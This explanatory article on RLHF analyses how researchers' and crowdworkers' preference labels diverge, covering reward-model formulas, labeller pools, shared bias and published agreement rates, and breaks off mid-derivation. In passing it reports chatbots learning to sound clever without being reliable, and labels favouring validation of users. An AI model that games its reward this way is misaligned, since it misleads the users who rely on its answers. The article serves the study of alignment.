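# Systematic Disagreement Between Researchers and Crowdworkers in Preference Labels

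## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as producing a good summary. People compare two or more of the system's responses to the same prompt and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each response a score. The system, which researchers call the policy, is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Many of the language models behind chatbots have been trained with some version of this method. Most of the people who compare responses are paid labellers, and their choices sometimes differ from those of the researchers who set the task. Some of these differences are random errors, but others may consistently favour the same kind of response, and the policy can then learn to produce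 that kind of response.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, at the beach. In his own summary, he mentions that it is a first date but calls himself terrified, which is stronger than the post's "nervous and excited." A language model's summary leaves out that this is a first date but contains nothing that the post contradicts. A researcher might pick the man's summary because the first date is the point of the post, while a crowdworker hired through an online marketplace such as Mechanical Turk might pick the model's because every statement in it is accurate.

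If the crowdworker misread the post, the disagreement comes from random error and more labels would settle it, because most of nine additional crowdworkers will side with the researcher. But crowdworkers in general may check summaries line by line for mistakes, which would be a shared bias. Most of the nine will then choose the model's summary too, and the designer will have paid for many labels that agree with each other but not with the researcher. The designer cannot tell from a single label whether the cause is random error or shared bias.

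### From samples to scores

Researchers ask people for comparisons because the alternatives have drawbacks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect cases where rewards written by hand went wrong, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Systems that learn from human demonstrations struggle to outdo their demonstrators, and judging an attempt at a task is easier than doing the task. Comparisons also work better than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

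Researchers first collect responses to each prompt from the current policy, and sometimes from older models or human writers as well. Stiennon and colleagues showed their labellers two summaries at a time. Ziegler and colleagues showed four and asked for the best one, reasoning that a labeller who has already read a long post may as well judge several summaries of it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Labellers often also record how sure they are (Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale), but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone discards these confidence ratings before training and keeps only which response the labeller preferred.

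The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that puts out one number, r, for a prompt and a response. To get from choices to numbers, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. The further A pulls ahead, the closer the probability gets to 1. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

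loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response),

averaged over the whole dataset.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the man's beach summary a score of 1.2 and the language model's summary 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the man's is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. If the labeller picks it, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller picks the other one, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. If ten people label the pair and seven pick the man's summary, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance is 70%, which means a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training on all ten labels therefore reduces the gap slightly, from 1 to about 0.85.

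This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

With the reward model in place, the policy can train. It starts as an ordinary language model that has already learned to imitate good examples. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in all three of these projects) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score comes with a deduction:

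R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. The penalty lowers the reward for responses that π is much more likely to produce than π₀. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores for very unfamiliar text may be unreliable.

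In the largest run of Stiennon and colleagues, β was 0.05 and the average log-ratio (the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) reached 14. The average penalty was therefore 0.7, about the lead in reward that one summary would have over another if labellers preferred it two to one. A policy can still drift a long way if the reward model scores its outputs highly enough to outweigh the penalty.

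Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that needs no further training. It draws n responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues tried it with n as high as 512. Its drift from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8 and only 5.2 for n = 512. Best-of-n optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, but it also favors responses that the reward model scores highly.

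Researchers can then repeat the process with new samples from the improved policy and new labels. The people who finally judge whether the policy improved usually come from the same pool as the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to test a model on the people whose choices trained it, because success shows that the policy fits those people's choices, not that the choices capture what the researchers care about.

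### Who does the labelling

Researchers label relatively few comparisons themselves, but they set the standard for the labellers they hire. Before hiring in bulk, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries, debated disagreements with a few early labellers, and then drafted instructions. They kept labelling occasionally so they could check each labeller's choices against their own. Ziegler and colleagues had less contact with their labellers. They sent the labelling company Scale AI instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves.

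Most of the data in the well-documented early work came from contractors, whom a project trains and keeps on. Stiennon and colleagues hired theirs through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished. New contractors went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or agreed too rarely with the researchers did not stay on. The written instructions listed six qualities in order of importance, starting with essence, clarity and accuracy, but gave no fixed rule for trading them off. Contractors were expected to learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

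Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screening them partly on how well they spotted sensitive content and whether they ranked responses as the researchers did, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The researchers told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore label the same pair differently in the two phases while following the instructions in both.

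Crowdworkers often get less time and preparation than contractors. *Nano* (2022), a project on steering language models with few labels, recruited Mechanical Turk workers from English-speaking countries who had an approval rating of at least 90 and at least 50 approved tasks, then selected among them by their performance on examples with known labels. It paid $0.02 a label, which it estimated at $9.60 an hour. This implies 480 labels an hour, or 7.5 seconds each. In *WebGPT* (2021), contractors took about ten minutes for each comparison of long answers with web sources attached. They had passed a paid trial and had a video and a detailed document to guide them. Both projects call their labels human feedback, but the two kinds probably have different faults.

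Experts are paid more for their professional knowledge. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used 51 lawyers to judge legal work and valued the time of the 40 recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125 an hour. Average pay at Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI laboratories, is about $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, compared with about $31 for an average AI trainer and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. Much expert work no longer consists of choosing between answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on Mercor's workers, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made those answers ideal. According to the report, they did this because chatbots trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever without being reliable enough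 to use.

Most comparisons, whoever makes them, get a single label. Ouyang and colleagues say this was because of cost, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted as many labelled comparisons as possible. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons, and getting three labels on each would have meant either tripling the labelling cost or collecting fewer than 22,000. They also found that discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, which suggests that even uncertain labels were useful. Measuring disagreement, however, requires several people to label the same comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used a small shared set for this, which made up 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions, and Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of theirs.

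Laboratories still buy human comparisons but disclose little about them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers it engages through data platforms, and it also lists training data generated by other models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (December 2025) records that the company uses both internal teams and outside vendors but has not disclosed what labellers earn or what instructions they currently receive. In much published research, an AI judge scores the responses instead. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) rates each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. People may then write the criteria or check the results. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote the criteria, a model applied them wherever no fixed rule could, and human checkers discarded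 every pair where they disagreed with the automatic preference.

### What the method takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the assumptions behind this method in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*: each person has a preference between the responses, the labelling task captures it, and where people disagree, pooling their answers recovers the true signal. Under these assumptions, labellers are like imprecise thermometers that all measure the same temperature. Any one reading may be off, but the average of many will be close.

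The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple model of how labellers choose. Suppose every response has a true quality r, and a labeller comparing A with B perceives the real gap plus an error e, and picks A whenever r(A) − r(B) + e is above zero. Suppose also that the errors are i.i.d., meaning that each label's error is drawn independently from the same distribution, whoever the labeller is and whatever the responses look like. If that distribution is logistic, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal, the chance of picking A is exactly the formula above. The scores depend on the prompt and the response, and the formula has no term for the labeller. It also gives each response only one score, which, as Lambert points out, has to combine the effects of helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with those of the labeller's culture and the layout of the screen.

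Stiennon and colleagues define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. The researchers' judgement is therefore the standard of quality, and the labellers' job is to estimate it in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues describe their result more cautiously, as a model fitted to the preferences of particular labellers, who were paid and worked under instructions that the researchers wrote.

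Ghafouri and colleagues consider the picture a reasonable approximation when labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Under those conditions, disagreement is mostly random error, and the designer with the disputed beach summary should simply buy more labels.

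## Random error, shared bias and different standards

Labellers can also depart from the researchers for reasons other than random error. Splitting the error in the model behind the Bradley-Terry formula into parts makes room for these other causes:

perceived gap = g + b + uᵢ + e

Here g is the gap according to the reference judgement (the one used as the standard), b is a departure from g shared by the whole pool, uᵢ is a departure peculiar to labeller i, and e is random error drawn afresh for each label. Both b and uᵢ depend on features of the responses, such as their length. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) similarly split label errors into a part that comes from the item, a part that comes from the labeller and a part that varies between occasions. In one example, a labeller twice calls a true claim about vitamin D false, probably for lack of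 medical knowledge. In another, a labeller correctly says that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then gets it wrong on a second try.

A difference of standards has no term in the formula, because it is a dispute about g.

| Kind of disagreement | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A departure from the reference judgement that is independent across labellers and unrelated to the features of the responses | The same person, given the same pair again after forgetting it, often chooses differently |
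| Personal taste | A stable leaning of one labeller towards some feature, which the rest of the pool does not share | The same person makes the same choice again, but other labellers do not |
| Shared bias | A leaning towards some feature that a pool has in common, and that its members would drop if they knew or noticed what the reference judges do | New labellers from the pool make the same choice, until they get more time, missing facts or clearer instructions |
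| Different standards | Two groups both judge competently but want different things | The groups still choose differently when both have the facts and enough time |

The crowdworker who preferred the language model's summary of the beach date could fit any row. They may have misread something, followed a habit that the whole pool shares, or personally disliked dramatic words like "terrified". Or crowdworkers may know that the first date is the point of the post and still think that an inaccurate word makes a summary worse than a gap does.

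Shared bias and different standards look the same in a dataset, because either one makes crowdworkers reliably pick B where the researchers pick A. Telling them apart requires changing the labeling conditions and seeing whether the choices change.

### What i.i.d. errors require

The scores converge to g as labels accumulate only if b and uᵢ are zero and the remaining errors are i.i.d. Under these conditions, if each label has a 70% chance of matching the reference judgement, the majority of nine labels matches it 90% of the time and the majority of 25 matches it 98%.

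Averaging more labels reduces random error more slowly when labellers' errors are correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustration in which 1,000 labellers each label a pair once, in groups of 200 that share a vendor and working conditions, and errors within a group have a correlation ρ of 0.1. Under a standard formula from survey research, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the group size, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 labels are then about as informative as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured ρ among people who label preferences. Personal tastes cause a similar loss. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, so their average reflects the tastes of only about 40 people, however many labels each one produces.

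Errors that depend on what the responses look like are worse, because collecting more labels does not remove them. Suppose that on some pairs, the labelers' shared liking for confident answers cuts each label's chance of matching the reference judgement from 70% to 40%. The majority of nine labels then matches it only 27% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%, so buying more labels makes the designer more certain of the wrong answer.

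A bias shared by all labellers may do little harm if it is unrelated to the response itself. For example, labellers may all slightly favour whichever response appears on the left, but researchers can cancel out this bias by shuffling the positions. Shuffling does not cancel out a bias towards a certain length or tone, because these are part of the response.

### Hard cases

A labeller who prefers longer answers because they contain more may not be making a mistake. If the extra content is useful, the researchers would choose the longer answer too. One way to check for a bias towards length is to pad an answer without adding information and see whether the labeller still prefers the padded version. If the labeller prefers longer answers only when they contain more, and the researchers would still choose the short one, the two groups want different amounts of detail.

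Trusting a confident tone can be a sensible shortcut for someone with no time to check, as long as confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. The Mechanical Turk workers on *Nano* had about 7.5 seconds per label. If they would change their choices after looking up the facts, their trust in tone is a shared bias caused by the time limit. Researchers working at the same speed might well have the same bias, so hiring different people would not necessarily help.

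Researchers sometimes cause shared bias themselves by leaving a criterion out of their instructions. Labellers who follow those instructions correctly then all depart in the same direction from what the researchers wanted. This counts as shared bias because adding the criterion would change the labellers' choices. An instruction can also overemphasize a criterion. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning that a response admits what it does not know. They suspect that this instruction is part of the reason their models sometimes hedged on simple questions with one fairly clear answer.

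Labellers can agree closely and still produce poor labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a UCLA project that sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting labellers to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

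A whole pool of labellers may grow tired late in a session. Chew and colleagues class fatigue with the errors that vary from one occasion to the next, which is right if tired people simply click more carelessly. Their choices then move closer to 50/50, and collecting more labels makes up for it. But tired people may also skim, which could favour answers that look good at a glance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how to calculate the effect. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state shifts the chance of choosing A by δ, the overall chance shifts by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50/50 splits 53/47. Whether labellers tire at the same time doesn't change the size of this shift, only how precisely it can be measured.

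They are concerned more with distress than with tiredness. They propose that labellers under sustained strain, such as from long exposure to disturbing material, come to prefer responses that validate the user immediately and without conditions. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis, but the most direct test, whether the preference grows with exposure, needs records of individual labellers that companies keep private. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation. The arithmetic holds for any state that pushes choices in one direction, but nobody has shown that distress does so in preference labelling.

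### What real disagreements consist of

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several people had labelled each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that labellers disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to the same pair.

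Verbosity was the most common factor, playing a part in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the labellers had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Formatting played a part in 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some labellers missed or took less seriously than others did, accounted for 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 20% of disagreements involved two responses that refused in different ways.

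Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's individual preferences, and that reward models should not treat it as simple noise. The taxonomy supports this only in part. Three of the researchers assigned causes by reading the pairs, without asking the labellers, and their agreement with each other was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This method probably undercounts random error, because the text doesn't show misclicks and a reader who looks for a reason to disagree about two long answers will usually find one. It also misses biases that all the labellers share. If every labeller is fooled by the same confidently stated mistake, they agree, and the pair never enters the sample. The verbosity figure shows that people differ about length, but most of them could still prefer longer answers.

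Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, identified labelling errors by asking the labellers to review their own and each other's labels. For 500 pairs of sentences, four people decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One labeller called this a contradiction and later rejected that label, although two of the others accepted it.

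The labellers did not reaffirm 11% of their explanations. Dropping these raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, so slips had caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. Some labellers may have changed their minds because of the others' explanations. The procedure also cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares, because everyone would approve it again.

Both projects assume that a labeller already has a view. Ghafouri and colleagues, in a paper now titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this is always true. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same survey question almost at random when asked again months later. They argue that preference labelling is a measurement problem of a kind social scientists have long studied, and that researchers should find out whether answers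 reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings out of 100, they found 44 cases where somebody's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement faults, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, they compared prompts that meant the same thing in different words. About 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points.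 One labeller rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 and a paraphrase of it 0.

Such answers would count as random error under the repeat test. But the less consistent half of the labellers in PluriHarms rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A labeller can therefore be inconsistent from one label to the next and still lean in one direction overall, so a designer needs to check for a lean before assuming that inconsistent labels will cancel out.

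It is less clear how strongly these results support the broader claim. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the breakdown does not show how common non-attitudes are. They argue that inattention cannot explain the pattern, partly because people who failed attention checks had already been excluded from PluriHarms and partly because greetings produced non-attitudes while value-laden questions mostly produced constructed preferences. However, their definitions already separate the two categories by content. The scale may also partly explain the link between inconsistency and leniency, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent labellers would give a better reward model.

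Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistent labels do not show how a labeller interpreted the question. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass every repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference of standards even though they are answering different questions.

The best-documented case of raters applying different standards despite shared instructions comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts on eight qualities. They used the same detailed rubric and first practised together for 90 minutes. Reliability still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where values below 0.40 count as poor. Agreement was worst on how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist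 gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this quality, including 96% of those that a second psychiatrist gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist explained that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both rules are coherent, and an average of 3 would match neither psychiatrist's view. More labels from either person would only repeat the same rule. With just three psychiatrists, nobody can tell whether the strict rule is shared by a school of thought or held by one person. A rubric that demanded an explicit reminder would probably have brought the ratings closer together, but the psychiatrists could have followed it and still disagreed about whether chatbots need to give one.

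### Biased relative to whom

A pool can only be called biased relative to a reference judgement. If the researchers' judgement defines g, they have no bias by definition, and any shared bias belongs to the crowdworkers. Using the crowdworkers' judgement instead gives the researchers a bias of the same size in the opposite direction. Researchers are also a pool, usually a small one, and may share a taste for caveats or concise prose that few other people have.

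The argument for still using researchers' judgement is that they know what the system is for and have time to look up claims that crowdworkers have to take on trust. Training also helps people notice things that others miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked 94 crowdworkers on Prolific to judge chatbot replies to people in distress. One question was whether a reply endorsed the user's account of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. The majority of the crowdworkers missed 12 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators both identified. They also rated replies written as a friend and as a therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although across a larger set of replies, those in the friend role endorsed users' accounts more often.

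The sample of 30 is small, and the two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement. But the experiment separates whether a reply endorses the user's account from whether it comes across as helpful, which a single preference label mixes together. The trained annotators are the better reference for endorsement, while the crowdworkers were reporting their own impressions of helpfulness and could hardly be wrong about those. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement leaves people worse off, so their results do not show that the helpfulness ratings were mistaken.

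The argument against relying on researchers' labels is that researchers are not the people who will use the system. Kraus and Kroll argue that a model's training labels should represent its users when those users need to agree with its decisions, as in summarization or detecting toxic language. A crowdworker may well resemble the average user more than a machine learning researcher does. But crowdworkers judge answers to other people's questions, for pay and often in a hurry, while users know why they asked and find out later whether the answer worked.

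Ouyang and colleagues list several groups whose preferences shaped their models: the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, the customers who sent in prompts, and indirectly the customers' users. These groups can want different things. For example, a customer may want users to spend as long as possible on a platform, but the users may not want to. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that researchers, contractors or customers are the right source of preferences, and think no system can satisfy everyone at once.

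How much the choice of reference matters depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from earlier work on content analysis. At one end are things anyone can observe, such as how many times the name Susan appears in a document. In the middle are tasks with clear guidelines but some truly ambiguous items, such as blurry pictures. At the other end are judgements that draw on a person's own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. A count of names can be checked against the document, so researchers deserve more trust than crowdworkers only if they count more carefully. Checking can't produce a single right answer about whether a remark is sexist, so a designer has to decide whose judgement the system should follow.

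Most comparisons involve both questions of fact and questions of priority. Anyone can check that "terrified" overstates what the young man wrote in his post, but whether that matters more than leaving out the first date depends on who will read the summary and why. A crowdworker who overlooks the overstatement has made a mistake by any standard. If the crowdworker notices it and gives it more weight than the researchers do, that is bias only if the researchers' priorities are the right ones for those readers.

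## What agreement rates between researchers and labellers show

Most of the published evidence on how much labellers disagree with researchers consists of agreement rates. The best-known figures come from four projects between 2019 and 2022. These projects differ in how many options people chose from, what material they judged and how the project picked its labellers, and each of these differences affects the rate.

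### The published rates

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. One task was to pick the happiest continuation of a book passage, and another was to pick the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 questions that five labellers had already answered. The two researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, although their own team had defined both tasks. The four options often came from the same model and differed little, and each summary tended to have some flaw, so even a careful judge had to decide which flaw mattered most.

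The paper gives two different sets of figures for how often researchers agreed with labellers. The main text gives 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. A table in the appendix gives 44% and 38%, and lists the main text's figures as the rates at which labellers agreed with each other. The table is more likely to be right, because it lists all three kinds of pair together, with separate margins of error, and reading the wrong row would produce the main text's figures.

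Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, set out to raise this agreement. Their labellers chose between two summaries, so two people would agree 50% of the time by chance. On pairs of summaries from one small model, where they had the most labels from researchers, a labeller agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed 73% of the time. Both figures exclude comparisons where either person had no preference. Agreement also varied with the material. The weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when judging two samples from the same trained policy, and the best labellers agreed with them about 85% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human's. Researchers agreed with each other 65% of the time on similarly hard comparisons and 80% on similarly easy ones.

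OpenAI reported that the contractors who ranked responses to customers' prompts to train its InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had selected the first group partly for ranking responses as the researchers did, but they did not agree more closely with one another than the second group did.

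Anthropic's 2022 project to train a helpful and harmless assistant relied mostly on crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, who agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen which crowdworkers to keep based on their writing and had not filtered them by agreement. The crowdworkers were also judging replies to their own messages, so they knew what they had meant to ask, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess.

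| Project and material | Options | Two researchers | Researcher and labeller | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | 4 | 62 ± 5% | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 2% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% | 46 ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries from one small model | 2 | 73 ± 4% | 77 ± 2% | not given |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 2 | not given | 73 ± 3% | 72% |
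| Stiennon and colleagues, final evaluations | 2 | not given | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT, training contractors | 4 to 9, ranked | not given | not given | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 4 to 9, ranked | not given | not given | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2 | not given | about 63% | not given |

Agreement rates look worse with four options than with two because people agree less often by chance. The rates can be compared by measuring how far each is above chance, as a percentage of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. On this measure, Ziegler's two researchers scored about 49% on both tasks and Stiennon's researchers scored 46%, so researchers were about equally consistent in the two projects. Agreement between labellers and researchers varied more. On Reddit summaries, it was 17% in Ziegler's earlier project and 54% in Stiennon's later one. Between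 Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers, it was 26%.

The two summarization projects also filtered their labellers in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues had trained and selected their labellers to agree with them, so their 77% agreement rate is weak evidence of what a fresh group of crowdworkers would choose. In the earlier project, Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted labellers, collected questions on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into its freelancers' work. It dropped freelancers who did badly on these questions. This filter removes careless people, but if the trusted labellers had misunderstood what the researchers wanted, it would also have removed freelancers who had understood.

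Agreement rose further, to about 95%, when Stiennon's researchers discussed a comparison with each other. Similarly, in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators who had or were studying for PhDs ranked long research reports, and their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed the cases they disagreed on. Much of the initial disagreement may therefore have come from one person noticing something another had missed. But people also defer to confident colleagues, and neither project could tell whether people changed their minds because of evidence or deference.

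### Why one rate is not enough

The agreement rate between researchers and labellers alone does not show whether labellers make independent mistakes or share a systematic disagreement with researchers. Suppose that researchers always agree with each other about which of two responses is better, and that each labeller agrees with them 75% of the time. If each labeller makes independent mistakes on a quarter of the comparisons, two labellers will agree with each other 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If all labellers disagree with the researchers on the same quarter of the comparisons, two labellers will agree 100% of the time. Collecting more labels per comparison would bring the majority closer to the researchers only in the first case.

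In computational linguistics, many researchers have treated a reliability score of 0.8 as a guarantee that labels are good enough. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* shows that machine learning can tolerate much less reliable labels if the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the model can learn that pattern, and its measured performance then overstates its real performance. By this argument, a project with 77% agreement could have a serious problem even if one with 63% has perfectly usable data.

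High agreement among labellers does not show that their judgement is good. The InstructGPT team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. So the models had learned preferences that the labellers shared, and had not just memorized the tastes of a few people. Those shared preferences could reflect good judgement, a liking for longer answers, or both.

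Asking the same person twice helps show how much disagreement could come from people's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their original preference was slight. This is a small sample from a task about personal taste, but if people disagree with themselves that often, 73% agreement between two people is not surprising.

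*Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes interpreting labellers' agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with each other. If both are low, the items are probably ambiguous or difficult. Under this scheme, data counts as straightforward and of good quality when both are high. That is too generous for preference labels, because labellers who share a strong bias would also score highly on both.

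Pooling several labels shows how much of the gap comes from labellers' random error. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single label matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the most common of three labels matched it 77% of the time. Independent errors would produce about the same gain. If every comparison were equally hard, labellers who agree with each other 72% of the time would each make their pool's usual choice 83% of the time, and the majority of three would make it 92% of the time. Agreement with a researcher would then rise from 72% to 78% with three labels, and more labels could raise it to at most 83%.

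The remaining disagreement could come from a bias that the labellers share or from the researchers' own random errors. Because researchers make such errors, even a perfect set of labels would not match a single researcher's choice every time. The gain from 72% to 77% shows that the labellers made random errors, but it doesn't show which explanation accounts for the remaining disagreement.

Anthropic measured how often its researchers, crowdworkers and reward models agreed on about 320 comparisons. The largest reward model was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One explanation is that a model fitted to tens of thousands of labels approximates the crowdworkers' average preferences without each individual's random errors. If so, at least some of the 37% disagreement was random. The small improvement might suggest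 that the rest was bias the crowdworkers shared, but the researchers' own errors and the model's mistakes would also limit the improvement. Anthropic also suspected that the sample was unusual, because the reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

### Comparing two pools while allowing for noise in both

Three rates together can do what one cannot. The calculation below is an illustration and none of the four projects used it. It needs the agreement between two researchers (a_rr), between two labellers (a_cc) and between a researcher and a labeller (a_rc), all on the same comparisons with K options each:

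cosine = (a_rc − 1/K) / √[(a_rr − 1/K)(a_cc − 1/K)]

To see why this works, take one comparison, and let p_k be the share of researchers who would pick option k and q_k the share of labellers who would. If people choose independently, two researchers agree with probability Σp_k², two labellers with probability Σq_k², and a researcher and a labeller with probability Σp_k q_k. The shares in each pool add up to 1, so subtracting 1/K from these sums gives

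Σ(p_k − 1/K)², Σ(q_k − 1/K)² and Σ(p_k − 1/K)(q_k − 1/K).

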